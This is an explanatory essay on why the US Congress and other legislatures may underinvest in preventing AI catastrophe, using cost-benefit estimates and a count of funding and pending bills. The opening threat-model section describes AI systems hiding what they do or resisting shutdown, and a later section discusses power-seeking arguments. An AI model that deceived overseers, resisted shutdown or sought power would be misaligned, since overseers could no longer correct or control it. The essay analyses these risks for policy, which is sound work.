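# Why legislatures underinvest in preventing AI catastrophe

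## What legislatures are said to neglect, and how to judge it

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes harm on a national or global scale, such as mass death or, in the extreme case, human extinction. Many AI researchers think such an event is possible, as do some of the people who build the most capable systems, and many who hold this view say legislatures do far too little to prevent it. The US Congress draws much of the criticism. Several of the leading AI companies are American, and as of early December 2026 Congress had passed no law aimed at the danger, though members had introduced several bills.

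Critics say legislatures underinvest in preventing AI catastrophe, meaning that they devote less money, lawmaking or attention to it than the expected damage would justify. Congress's interest rose sharply in September 2026, when dozens of members called for urgent action within days of public warnings from AI company staff (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Because the situation is changing, any statement about how little Congress has done needs a date.

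### The danger and the people who warn of it

Most of the warnings concern either loss of control or deliberate misuse. In a loss of control, one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review whose advisory panel had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They argue that a system would need both the ability to undermine human control, for instance by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown, and a tendency to use that ability. People would also have to deploy it where it could do damage, such as in a power grid or with free access to cloud computing.

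The tendency need not involve malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The goal it had learned matched the intended one only while the coin stayed put. This error is harmless in a game, but the worry is that a system with far more influence could make the same sort of error.

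Misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to do mass harm, say by making a biological weapon, is easier to picture. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much protection the practical difficulties of obtaining such a weapon still give.

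Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses for comparison a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers.

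Worry about AI catastrophe goes back to the founders of computing, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. A convenient starting point for the public and political debate is a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement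 might open up discussion, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported.

The statement did that, but it settles less than people sometimes claim. The signatories gave no probability, named no law and asked for no sum of money, so people who disagreed about all three could sign. It is good evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but hardly any evidence of how much a legislature should do about it.

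There is also a respectable case for addressing other problems first. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, a July 2025 commentary from the think tank Brookings, welcomed policymakers' shift away from extinction risk. It argued that time and money are short, that other AI harms are more urgent, and that systems able to threaten humanity looked remote. The last claim relied on signs that AI progress had slowed, and it has held up poorly. Bengio and colleagues found that capabilities kept improving through 2025, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, and they have improved a great deal more since. The point about scarce time and money still holds, because time that a committee spends on extinction is unavailable for problems such as fraud.

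### What a legislature can invest

Funding is the most obvious thing legislatures are said to neglect. A legislature can pay for safety research, testing of AI models, or stockpiles and defences that would limit the harm if something went wrong. Because funding is also the easiest thing to count, people are tempted to count only that.

Binding rules cost the government very little and may matter more than public spending. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they planned to manage the risks of their most capable models, and that most such measures remained voluntary. A company can revise a voluntary promise when a competitor catches up, but it faces a penalty for breaking a law. Legislatures can also reduce protection by passing a national law that overrides stricter state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption,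 so an additional statute doesn't necessarily mean more protection.

Enforcing rules takes people who can tell whether a company is obeying them, so expert staff and agencies are a separate investment from the rules themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three main bills before Congress in early December 2026 would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Legislators also need their own experts, but they limit how many they have. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that it would be "a waste" to have staff learn extensively about AI when a special committee could do that work.

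Preventing AI catastrophe also takes a legislature's time, which people outside politics tend to forget. When the September 2026 warnings came, the House of Representatives had four working days left before a six-week recess and an election. Most legislation in the Senate needs 60 of the 100 votes (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), and winning over the other party takes time too. Before a legislature can commit any money, rules or staff, somebody has to draft a bill, hold hearings on it, amend it and schedule it. A member can therefore sincerely favour committing all three and still contribute nothing, because they always have something more pressing to do.

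### Terms the argument depends on

**Expected loss** is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. *The Economics of Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser 1996) gives the example of a town on a river. If a flood comes, there is a two-in-three chance that the water stays less than 12 feet above normal and a one-in-three chance that it rises higher. The town can do nothing, build a levee (a flood bank), or set aside wetlands to soak up some of the water.

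| | Loss at lower water | Loss at higher water | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 100 | 47 |
| Build a levee | 0 | 150 | 50 |
| Set aside wetlands | 15 | 80 | 37 |

The expected loss from doing nothing is (2/3 × 20) + (1/3 × 100), or about 47. The levee keeps the town dry in most floods, but when it fails, the damage is worse than if nobody had built it, and on average the town loses more than it would by doing nothing. Wetlands never keep the town completely dry, but they are the best choice. Zeckhauser thought people might well choose the levee anyway, because it eliminates the loss in one of the two scenarios. The example matters for judging legislatures because a council that built the levee would look diligent on any list of flood measures, even though it had raised the town's expected loss.

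**Prevention** is what people do before a disaster to make it less likely or less harmful, such as fitting a smoke alarm. **Relief** is what they pay out afterwards, such as a collection for a family whose house burned down. For most disasters, a society can trade some prevention for relief, or the reverse. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive relief, and the usual means of compensation can fail even in lesser catastrophes. Zeckhauser remarks that neither insurance nor lawsuits would have been any use against nuclear war.

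A **public good** is a benefit that nobody can be shut out of, such as the light from a street lamp. Suppose ten households on a dark lane would each gain 100 from a lamp that costs 500. Together they would gain 1,000, so the lamp is worth buying. But no household will pay 500 for a benefit of 100, and each has reason to hope that the others will pay for it. Holding back in that hope is called **free riding**. Safety from an AI catastrophe is also a public good, because a measure that prevented one would protect even those who had refused to pay for it. The usual answer is to let a government tax all ten households and buy the lamp. But when a danger crosses borders, governments face the same problem as the households, because each can hope that the others will pay to prevent it.

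A **concentrated interest** is a small number of people or firms that each have a large stake in a decision. A **diffuse interest** is a very large number of people who each have a small or uncertain stake. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis. The limit earns each of 200 licence holders an extra 5,000 a year, or 1 million in total, and costs each of 500,000 residents an extra 4 a year, or 2 million in total. The residents lose twice as much as the licence holders gain, but the licence holders are the ones who go to the council meeting, because people will give up an evening for 5,000 a year but not for 4.

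**Salience** is how much an issue weighs when people vote or when legislators set priorities, as distinct from how worried they say they are. Zeckhauser notes that people buy flood insurance shortly after a widely discussed disaster and soon let it lapse, although the river is as dangerous as before. With AI, salience and stated worry are easy to confuse. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the poll doesn't show whether any of them would change their vote over the issue.

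### The order of the questions

Someone who wants to judge the charge, and to find out what lies behind it, can go through it in five steps.

1. Set a benchmark: estimate how much prevention would be worth paying for, given the size of the danger and how far a measure would reduce it.
2. Count what legislatures have done, in money, rules, staff and time, and compare the count with the benchmark.
3. If there is a shortfall, work out what else ought to be true under each proposed explanation, and check.
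4. Compare AI with other dangers that legislatures have faced, to see whether the same causes had the same effects there.
5. Choose a remedy that acts on the cause the evidence supports.

The explanations need the most careful checking because all of them sound plausible. If voters are the cause, politicians should gain little at the polls from preventing disasters and more from handing out relief. If organised interests are the cause, bills should stall where the companies object and advance where they consent. If attention is the cause, legislative activity should rise after an alarming event and later fall, even though the danger hasn't changed. If the legislature's own rules are the cause, some bills with wide support should never reach a vote. If fear of other countries is the cause, some members should accept the danger but still oppose acting unless other countries do too. Several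 of these explanations can hold at once. All of them are consistent with Congress having passed no law, so that fact doesn't favour any one of them.

That fact would also fit a legislature that had made no mistake. The most common error in discussions of this subject is probably to explain a shortfall before showing that there is one. In *Three Fragments From a Sociologist's Notebooks*, Merton (1987) called the missing step "establishing the phenomenon" and observed that scholars universally accept it in principle but depart from it in practice.

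A critic who counts AI laws, finds very few and goes straight on to blame lobbyists has confirmed that there are few laws without checking whether there are too few. The catalogue *Hoaxes Throughout History* includes an old story about a similar error. Reports spread that a boy in Silesia had grown a golden tooth. A professor of medicine examined him, confirmed that the tooth was gold, and attributed it to an unusual alignment of the planets, but he never checked whether the tooth had grown that way. Chewing later wore the gold down, revealing that it was a thin layer of metal someone had skilfully fitted over the tooth.

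The critic also cannot assume that politicians always neglect unlikely disasters, because they sometimes overspend on preventing them. Zeckhauser describes American schools, already short of money, that removed asbestos at great cost under pressure from parents, although it posed little risk. A low count may also reflect caution about weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Whether Congress has been careful or negligent depends on the size of the danger and on what the available measures would achieve, and we cannot determine either from a theory of lobbying or of voters.

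The order also matters for remedies. A campaign to alarm the public could do some good if legislators are idle because voters do not care, but it would spend its money on the wrong people if a majority of members are already alarmed and cannot get a bill to the floor.

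## Estimating how much prevention is worth paying for

Anyone who says that legislatures spend too little on preventing AI catastrophe needs an estimate of how much would be enough. Governments already have a method for making one. When a transport department decides whether to build a crash barrier, it puts a money value on the deaths the barrier would prevent and compares that with the cost. The same method works for a catastrophe, although it is much harder to know how far a measure lowers the risk.

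### What a small cut in risk is worth

Economists call the money value the **value of a statistical life**. It is not the price of any particular person. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one person would live who would otherwise have died, so the group values one statistical life at $10 million. Researchers either ask people what they would pay or infer it from behaviour, for instance from the extra wages that dangerous jobs command. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

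The value of a preventive measure is then:

people protected × value per life × reduction in each person's probability of death

The United States has 330 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, a measure that lowered everyone's chance of death by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%, would avoid 330,000 deaths on average and be worth $3.3 trillion, about a tenth of a year's national output. A cut of 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000, would be worth $33 billion.

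Percentage points are easy to confuse with per cent here. Lowering a 5% risk by 0.1 per cent leaves a risk of 4.995%, a reduction worth only $165 billion.

Agencies also discount benefits, counting them for less the later they come. At a yearly rate of 7%, they divide a benefit ten years away by 1.07 ten times, which roughly halves it. The table varies the inputs to the $3.3 trillion example.

| Change to the example | Value of the measure |
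|---|---|
| None: everyone would have died, and the benefit comes now | $3.3 trillion |
| Value each life at $7 million | $2.3 trillion |
| Assume the catastrophe kills only five people in nine | $1.8 trillion |
| Benefit comes in ten years, discounted at 3% | $2.5 trillion |
| Benefit comes in ten years, discounted at 7% | $1.7 trillion |
| $7 million, five in nine, and ten years at 7% | $0.65 trillion |
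| Cut the risk by 0.01 points instead of 0.1 | $0.33 trillion |
| Cut the risk by 0.001 points instead of 0.1 | $0.033 trillion |

Cautious assumptions about the value of a life, the number of deaths and discounting together divide the estimate by about five. Assuming a smaller reduction in risk can easily divide it by a hundred, and nobody has measured how large the reduction would be. The estimate therefore depends much more on what the measure would achieve than on the $10 million price put on a life, which people who find such pricing distasteful tend to attack.

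### The argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the test that agencies already apply to road safety would justify more spending on prevention. They leave out future generations, although many arguments for preventing extinction appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They think this appeal is a poor guide for a democracy because many voters reject its premise, and accepting it in full would require imposing extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk.

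They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, focusing on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Their ten-year programme for the United States includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Using the most cautious combination in the table, they value that reduction at $646 billion. Even if the government counted only Americans already alive, the benefit would be about $517 billion. With the inputs they consider more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

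The weak point is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a very large set of worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and to judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. That may be right, but it is a judgement they have no data to test. Under their cautious assumptions, the programme stops paying for itself if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. It also does worse if benefits are measured in years of healthy life, as is common in medicine. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At the older figure of $50,000, which they reject as outdated, the programme as a whole would cost more than it is worth.

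A bundle of measures can also pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts are bad value, so the AI part needs its own test. Shulman and Thornley put AI safety and governance at no more than $10 billion of the total. Under the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. The full programme has to lower it by about 1 in 1,600. If AI is dangerous, the case for modest spending on AI safety is therefore much stronger than the case for the whole programme.

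Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of national income the country should devote to the problem. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines people who give up some consumption now to reduce a one-time chance of extinction. They have found the best share, *s*, when

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here δ is the probability of extinction and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with low values: 1% for δ, 180 for *V* and 0.01 for η. Their product is 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 2% of its income.

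His full model assumes that spending reduces risk more effectively than this, and in its central case the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP. Because the inputs are very uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in the 33.1% of runs where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the central case, the best amount would be zero. Jones nevertheless told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

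The 8.1% figure is best read as an illustration of how much people value staying alive. It would come to about $2.5 trillion a year, and nobody has identified enough AI safety projects to spend that much on. When Shulman and Thornley tried to specify what the money would buy, the total came to $10 billion over a decade.

### Why separate estimates do not add up

The calculations so far have treated each measure as if it were the only one available. This matters little when a measure is cheap, but an expensive one makes people poorer, which changes how much the next one is worth. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show this in *Averting Catastrophes* with two dangers, each of which would halve consumption at some future date. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. People would give up 40% to avert one of them, so each project passes the usual cost-benefit test on its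 own.

Yet the society should avert only one of the dangers. In Martin and Pindyck's units of welfare, where a number closer to zero is better, averting neither danger scores −5, averting one scores −4.62, and averting both scores −4.73. People who have already given up 35% of their consumption feel a further cut more sharply. For the same reason, the society would pay 60% of its consumption to avert both dangers, rather than the 80% that two separate estimates would suggest.

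A government also cannot simply rank projects by benefit relative to cost and work down the list. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the best plan is to skip the project that ranks highest by far and carry out the other two. They also applied the method to rough numbers for seven real dangers, not including AI. If society is moderately averse to risk, it should avert all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If it is more averse, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism or storms.

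Taxpayers would also have to pay for defences against pandemics and nuclear war. This matters little if AI safety work costs $10 billion over a decade, because that is such a small part of the economy, but it would matter a great deal if the work cost 8% of GDP.

Preventive measures can overlap at any scale, so that adopting one reduces the benefit of another. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a disaster. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 more. Valuing ten AI bills separately against today's risk and adding up the results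 would therefore probably overstate the benefits Congress has forgone.

### How probable the catastrophe is

The probability of an AI catastrophe limits what prevention can be worth, because no measure can remove more risk than there is. Estimates of that probability vary widely. Jones notes that the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the risk at 10% over a century.

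A 2022 forecasting tournament compared specialists with "superforecasters", people who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist saw a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster saw a 1% chance. The superforecasters' figure for AI alone therefore can't be higher than 1%. The specialists put the chance of extinction from AI alone this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

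Some of the spread comes from asking about different events, to which the same person can consistently give very different probabilities. The researchers' survey covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, while Shulman and Thornley count any event that kills 5 billion people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the death of more than 10% of the world's population.

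None of the estimates has a track record. Shulman and Thornley concede that in an earlier survey, small changes in question wording changed researchers' answers by an implausible amount. The 2022 and 2023 figures also predate several years of rapid progress, which is a reason to expect powerful systems sooner but doesn't settle whether they will be dangerous.

The estimates are still good enough to test whether the $10 billion is worth spending. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade, and a 1% risk is about 0.1%. Under the cautious assumptions, the spending would pay for itself if it removed about 0.3% of the larger risk or 1.5% of the smaller one. Either seems achievable. But if AI accounted for only a tenth of the superforecasters' total, the spending would have to remove about 15% of the AI risk, which is much harder to believe.

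Public policy discussions often class AI catastrophe as a "low-probability, high-consequence" event. The label fits the superforecasters' numbers fairly well, since 1% over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, but it doesn't fit a figure of several per cent. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within a decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

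The estimated probability of catastrophe affects which theories can explain neglect. Some hold that people treat a one-in-a-million chance as zero, or that a politician can safely assume a rare disaster will fall in someone else's term. These theories would not explain why a legislator who believed the 5% figure still did nothing. "Unprecedented" is a safer description than "low-probability", because no AI catastrophe has yet happened, whichever estimate is right. Theories about dangers that nobody has experienced can therefore still apply.

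### Reasons to doubt that there is a shortfall

One objection to the whole calculation is that the experts' percentages are poorly supported. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a leading argument for expecting AI systems to take control. The argument is that because power is useful for almost any goal, many capable systems will seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but thinks the conclusion needs far more support. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but they care about other things too, so few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and even fewer want to rule the world.

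Defenders usually reply that developers may give a system the wrong goals by accident. Thorstad agrees that they will to some degree, but says the best-known examples involve very simple systems and errors far too small to cause a catastrophe. Modern language models have a good grasp of what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

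The bank-robber point is a good reason to be suspicious of any claim that catastrophe follows from the nature of goals. The GPT-4o exchange is weaker evidence, because a system can describe the right action in conversation and still do something else when pursuing a task. More importantly for a budget, an unproven danger may still be worth guarding against. Thorstad's objections could justify cutting a 5% estimate greatly, but they would have to bring it down to a small fraction of 1% to defeat the case for spending $10 billion.

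They also do not address misuse, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate route to extinction.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but think human and organisational change will set the pace. If they are right, society has more time to adapt than the most alarmed forecasts suggest, and legislators have less reason to slow the technology down. They also warn that protecting existing arrangements for their own sake has downsides, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks, so their view is not the case for doing little that it is sometimes taken to be. They disagree with other critics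 of Congress largely about which protections to fund.

Delay can also do harm, which we can estimate with the same formula. Suppose a licensing law held up medical advances for one year, and those advances would have saved 50,000 American lives. At $10 million each, the loss is $500 billion. The law would have to cut the risk of everyone's death by 0.015 percentage points to make up for it. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI would itself greatly reduce mortality, people who care only about their own lives might rationally accept quite large risks to get it. This is probably the best argument against strict rules, but it is much weaker against research or testing that delays nothing.

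The hardest objection to answer is that a law meant to lower the risk might fail to do so or even raise it. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the research institute LawAI, Winter and Bullock (2026) stress that governments have predicted technology badly. Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying one of the leading systems. Winter and Bullock add that if democracies restrict AI research, authoritarian states will almost certainly continue theirs.

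Such doubts can sharply reduce a law's value. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is only 0.002 percentage points, so the law is worth $66 billion instead of $330 billion. At even odds it is worth nothing, however terrible the catastrophe would be. A critic who cites the size of the danger to argue for a particular bill therefore also needs some reason to think the bill would work.

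### What to buy when people disagree

Some measures are useful because they help a government find out what else to do. Suppose a strict rule would cost $500 billion, and there is a one-in-ten chance that AI is dangerous in a way the rule would address. If it is, the rule would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, worth $3.3 trillion. Otherwise the rule would achieve nothing. Its expected benefit today is $330 billion, less than its cost, so a careful legislature would vote it down.

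Suppose a testing programme could reveal in time whether the danger was real. The legislature would adopt the rule only if the tests confirmed the danger, which gives a one-in-ten chance of gaining $2.8 trillion. The programme would therefore be worth up to $280 billion, even though the rule is not worth adopting today. An actual test would be worth less, because it would be less reliable and might come too late. But a legislator who doubts the danger and one who fears it could both vote for testing.

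Winter and Bullock build their strategy on this idea. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building up the ability to regulate well later, because hiring experts and setting up secure channels for information takes years. They recommend:

- requiring companies to publish their safety policies and report sensitive findings to government
- protecting employees who disclose serious dangers, even where the company has broken no law
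- paying for government and independent testing of the most capable models
- letting an agency update legal definitions, so that a threshold like SB 1047's doesn't go out of date

Most of these measures cost companies little. According to Winter and Bullock, a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. People who favour much stricter regulation can support these measures too, since an agency would need the same information and staff to enforce stricter rules.

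Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money this way. Even at $10 million per life and with no discounting, a trillion-dollar programme would have to lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points to justify its cost. That is nearly a third of the extinction risk from all causes over a decade, on the superforecasters' figures. A $10 billion programme would need only a hundredth of that reduction. A legislator who rejected it because of its cost would have to be very confident either that AI is safe or that the government would learn nothing useful.

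## Counting what legislatures have done about AI catastrophe

We can see whether legislatures fall short of the benchmark by counting the money they provide, how often members talk about AI, the bills they propose, and the laws in force. A legislature can do well on one measure and badly on another. At the end of 2025, for example, Britain had one of the best-funded government institutes for testing AI models but no law on the most capable ones.

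### Money

The Biden administration set up the American testing institute by executive order in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year. Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million in 2023 and had about £66 million for 2025–26.

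Shulman and Thornley's AI measures would cost at most $10 billion over ten years, or $1 billion a year, and CAISI's $10 million is about 1% of that. The comparison is rough because their figure covers research and governance as well as testing, the US government pays for some safety research elsewhere, and CAISI's budget may have grown since 2024. But even a tenfold increase would bring it to only a tenth of the benchmark. Britain's £66 million, or roughly $88 million, comes much closer to its proportionate share, which would be around $125 million a year because its economy is about an eighth the size of the American one.

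A budget can fall short of somebody's list and still be large enough, so a better test is what a little more money would achieve. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, another $10 million a year for a decade would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 6.5 million. Anyone who thinks the original $10 million was enough has to believe that doubling it would reduce the risk by less than that. This could be true if, for example, the institute couldn't find more qualified testers to hire, but the claim would need evidence.

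In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, so an authorised sum shouldn't be counted as money CAISI has received.

### Talk

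In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, excluding procedural remarks, for terms connected with AI and automation. The share of speeches containing such terms rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026.

Neither figure measures talk about catastrophe. Chueri and Törnberg were studying the politics of AI and work, and they made the first search broad so that they could sort the results afterwards. The share of AI speeches they linked to work grew from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore rose from about 0.19% of everything said to 0.57%, while all other AI speeches rose from about 0.87% to 1.13%. Work accounts for about three-fifths of the growth. Most warnings of disaster would be among the other AI speeches, alongside those on copyright, schools and every other AI topic,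 so these numbers don't show whether talk of catastrophe grew.

Speakers didn't seem very alarmed in the speeches about work either. Of the responses they proposed, 55.2% involved investing in AI or helping people adopt it, and 21.8% involved regulating or restricting it. The United States was among the countries whose speakers were most inclined to see AI as an opportunity.

The study has two gaps that matter for judging Congress. It covers only floor debates in lower houses, so it misses the Senate and all committee hearings, where much of the detailed work on AI takes place. It also stops in April 2026, before interest surged in Congress that September. Separately, we can estimate roughly what a cut in risk is worth in dollars, but we have no benchmark for what percentage of speeches should address it.

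### Bills

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills across the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Counts of introduced bills are a poor measure of what legislatures have done, because introducing a bill takes a member almost no effort. On 19 December 2024, Mitt Romney, who was retiring, and four other senators introduced *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which would have created a new office in the Commerce Department. That Congress ended 15 days later, and bills that haven't passed by the end of a Congress expire.

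Nine months later, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme under the Department of Energy. Companies that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme in their bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is meant to give Congress evidence for later regulation, which is close to the testing that doubters and believers could both support. The Senate sent the bill to committee on 29 September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action as of June 2026.

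Counting by title is worse still, because two proposals are called the "SAFE AI Act". AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*, which a senator introduced in July, would stop federal agencies from using certain AI models. The other, whose sponsors published an outline in November, is among the strictest proposals on catastrophe that Congress has seen. A keyword search finds both, so a researcher who relies on it will count one bill too many.

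As of 4 December 2026, three proposals dealt in detail with the most capable, or "frontier", models. Hashim and colleagues compare what the proposals would require companies to do. All three would also give the government power to block a dangerous model.

| Proposal | What a company would have to do | Who would test its models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standard to meet | Independent organisations | House bill with no formal Republican backer |
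| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations | Senate bill, announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Meet government safety standards, and accept liability when a model's unintended actions affect outsiders | Government staff inside the company | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

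Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be good at designing pathogens. Under MONITOR, the company would need a licence before releasing the model. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test the model before the company's own employees could start using it. Testing before internal use matters because a system could do damage inside a company without ever going on sale. Under FRONTIER, there would be no federal standard for the model to meet, so much would depend on the evaluators' findings and the government's willingness to step in.

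SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. The proposal's weakness is that most of its measures would begin only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the delayed measures would start in July 2028. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

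An earlier version of FRONTIER shows how private evaluation might work. Obernolte introduced it in July with five cosponsors, including Trahan, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The procedure comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

1. A company with revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, hires an evaluator that the government has licensed.
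2. The evaluator can see the company's unredacted records at any time. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.
3. The Secretary can suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. Renewing a 90-day order takes a fresh finding.
4. The company can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. Violating an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day.

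The evaluator would also have had to judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a cost-benefit test, so the bill would have left the evaluator to estimate how much the precautions reduce the risk.

The July bill sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" than Shulman and Thornley do. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, while their catastrophes kill 5 billion people. The same precautions may well help against both, but a count of every bill that mentions "catastrophic risk" includes measures against disasters of very different sizes.

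Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Their ban would stop companies from trying to build such systems, which the three bills in the table would allow under conditions. The ban would need a definition that inspectors could apply to unfinished systems, because identifying superintelligence only once it exists would be too late. Among the other proposals, SAFE's limits on the growth of abilities probably come closest to this.

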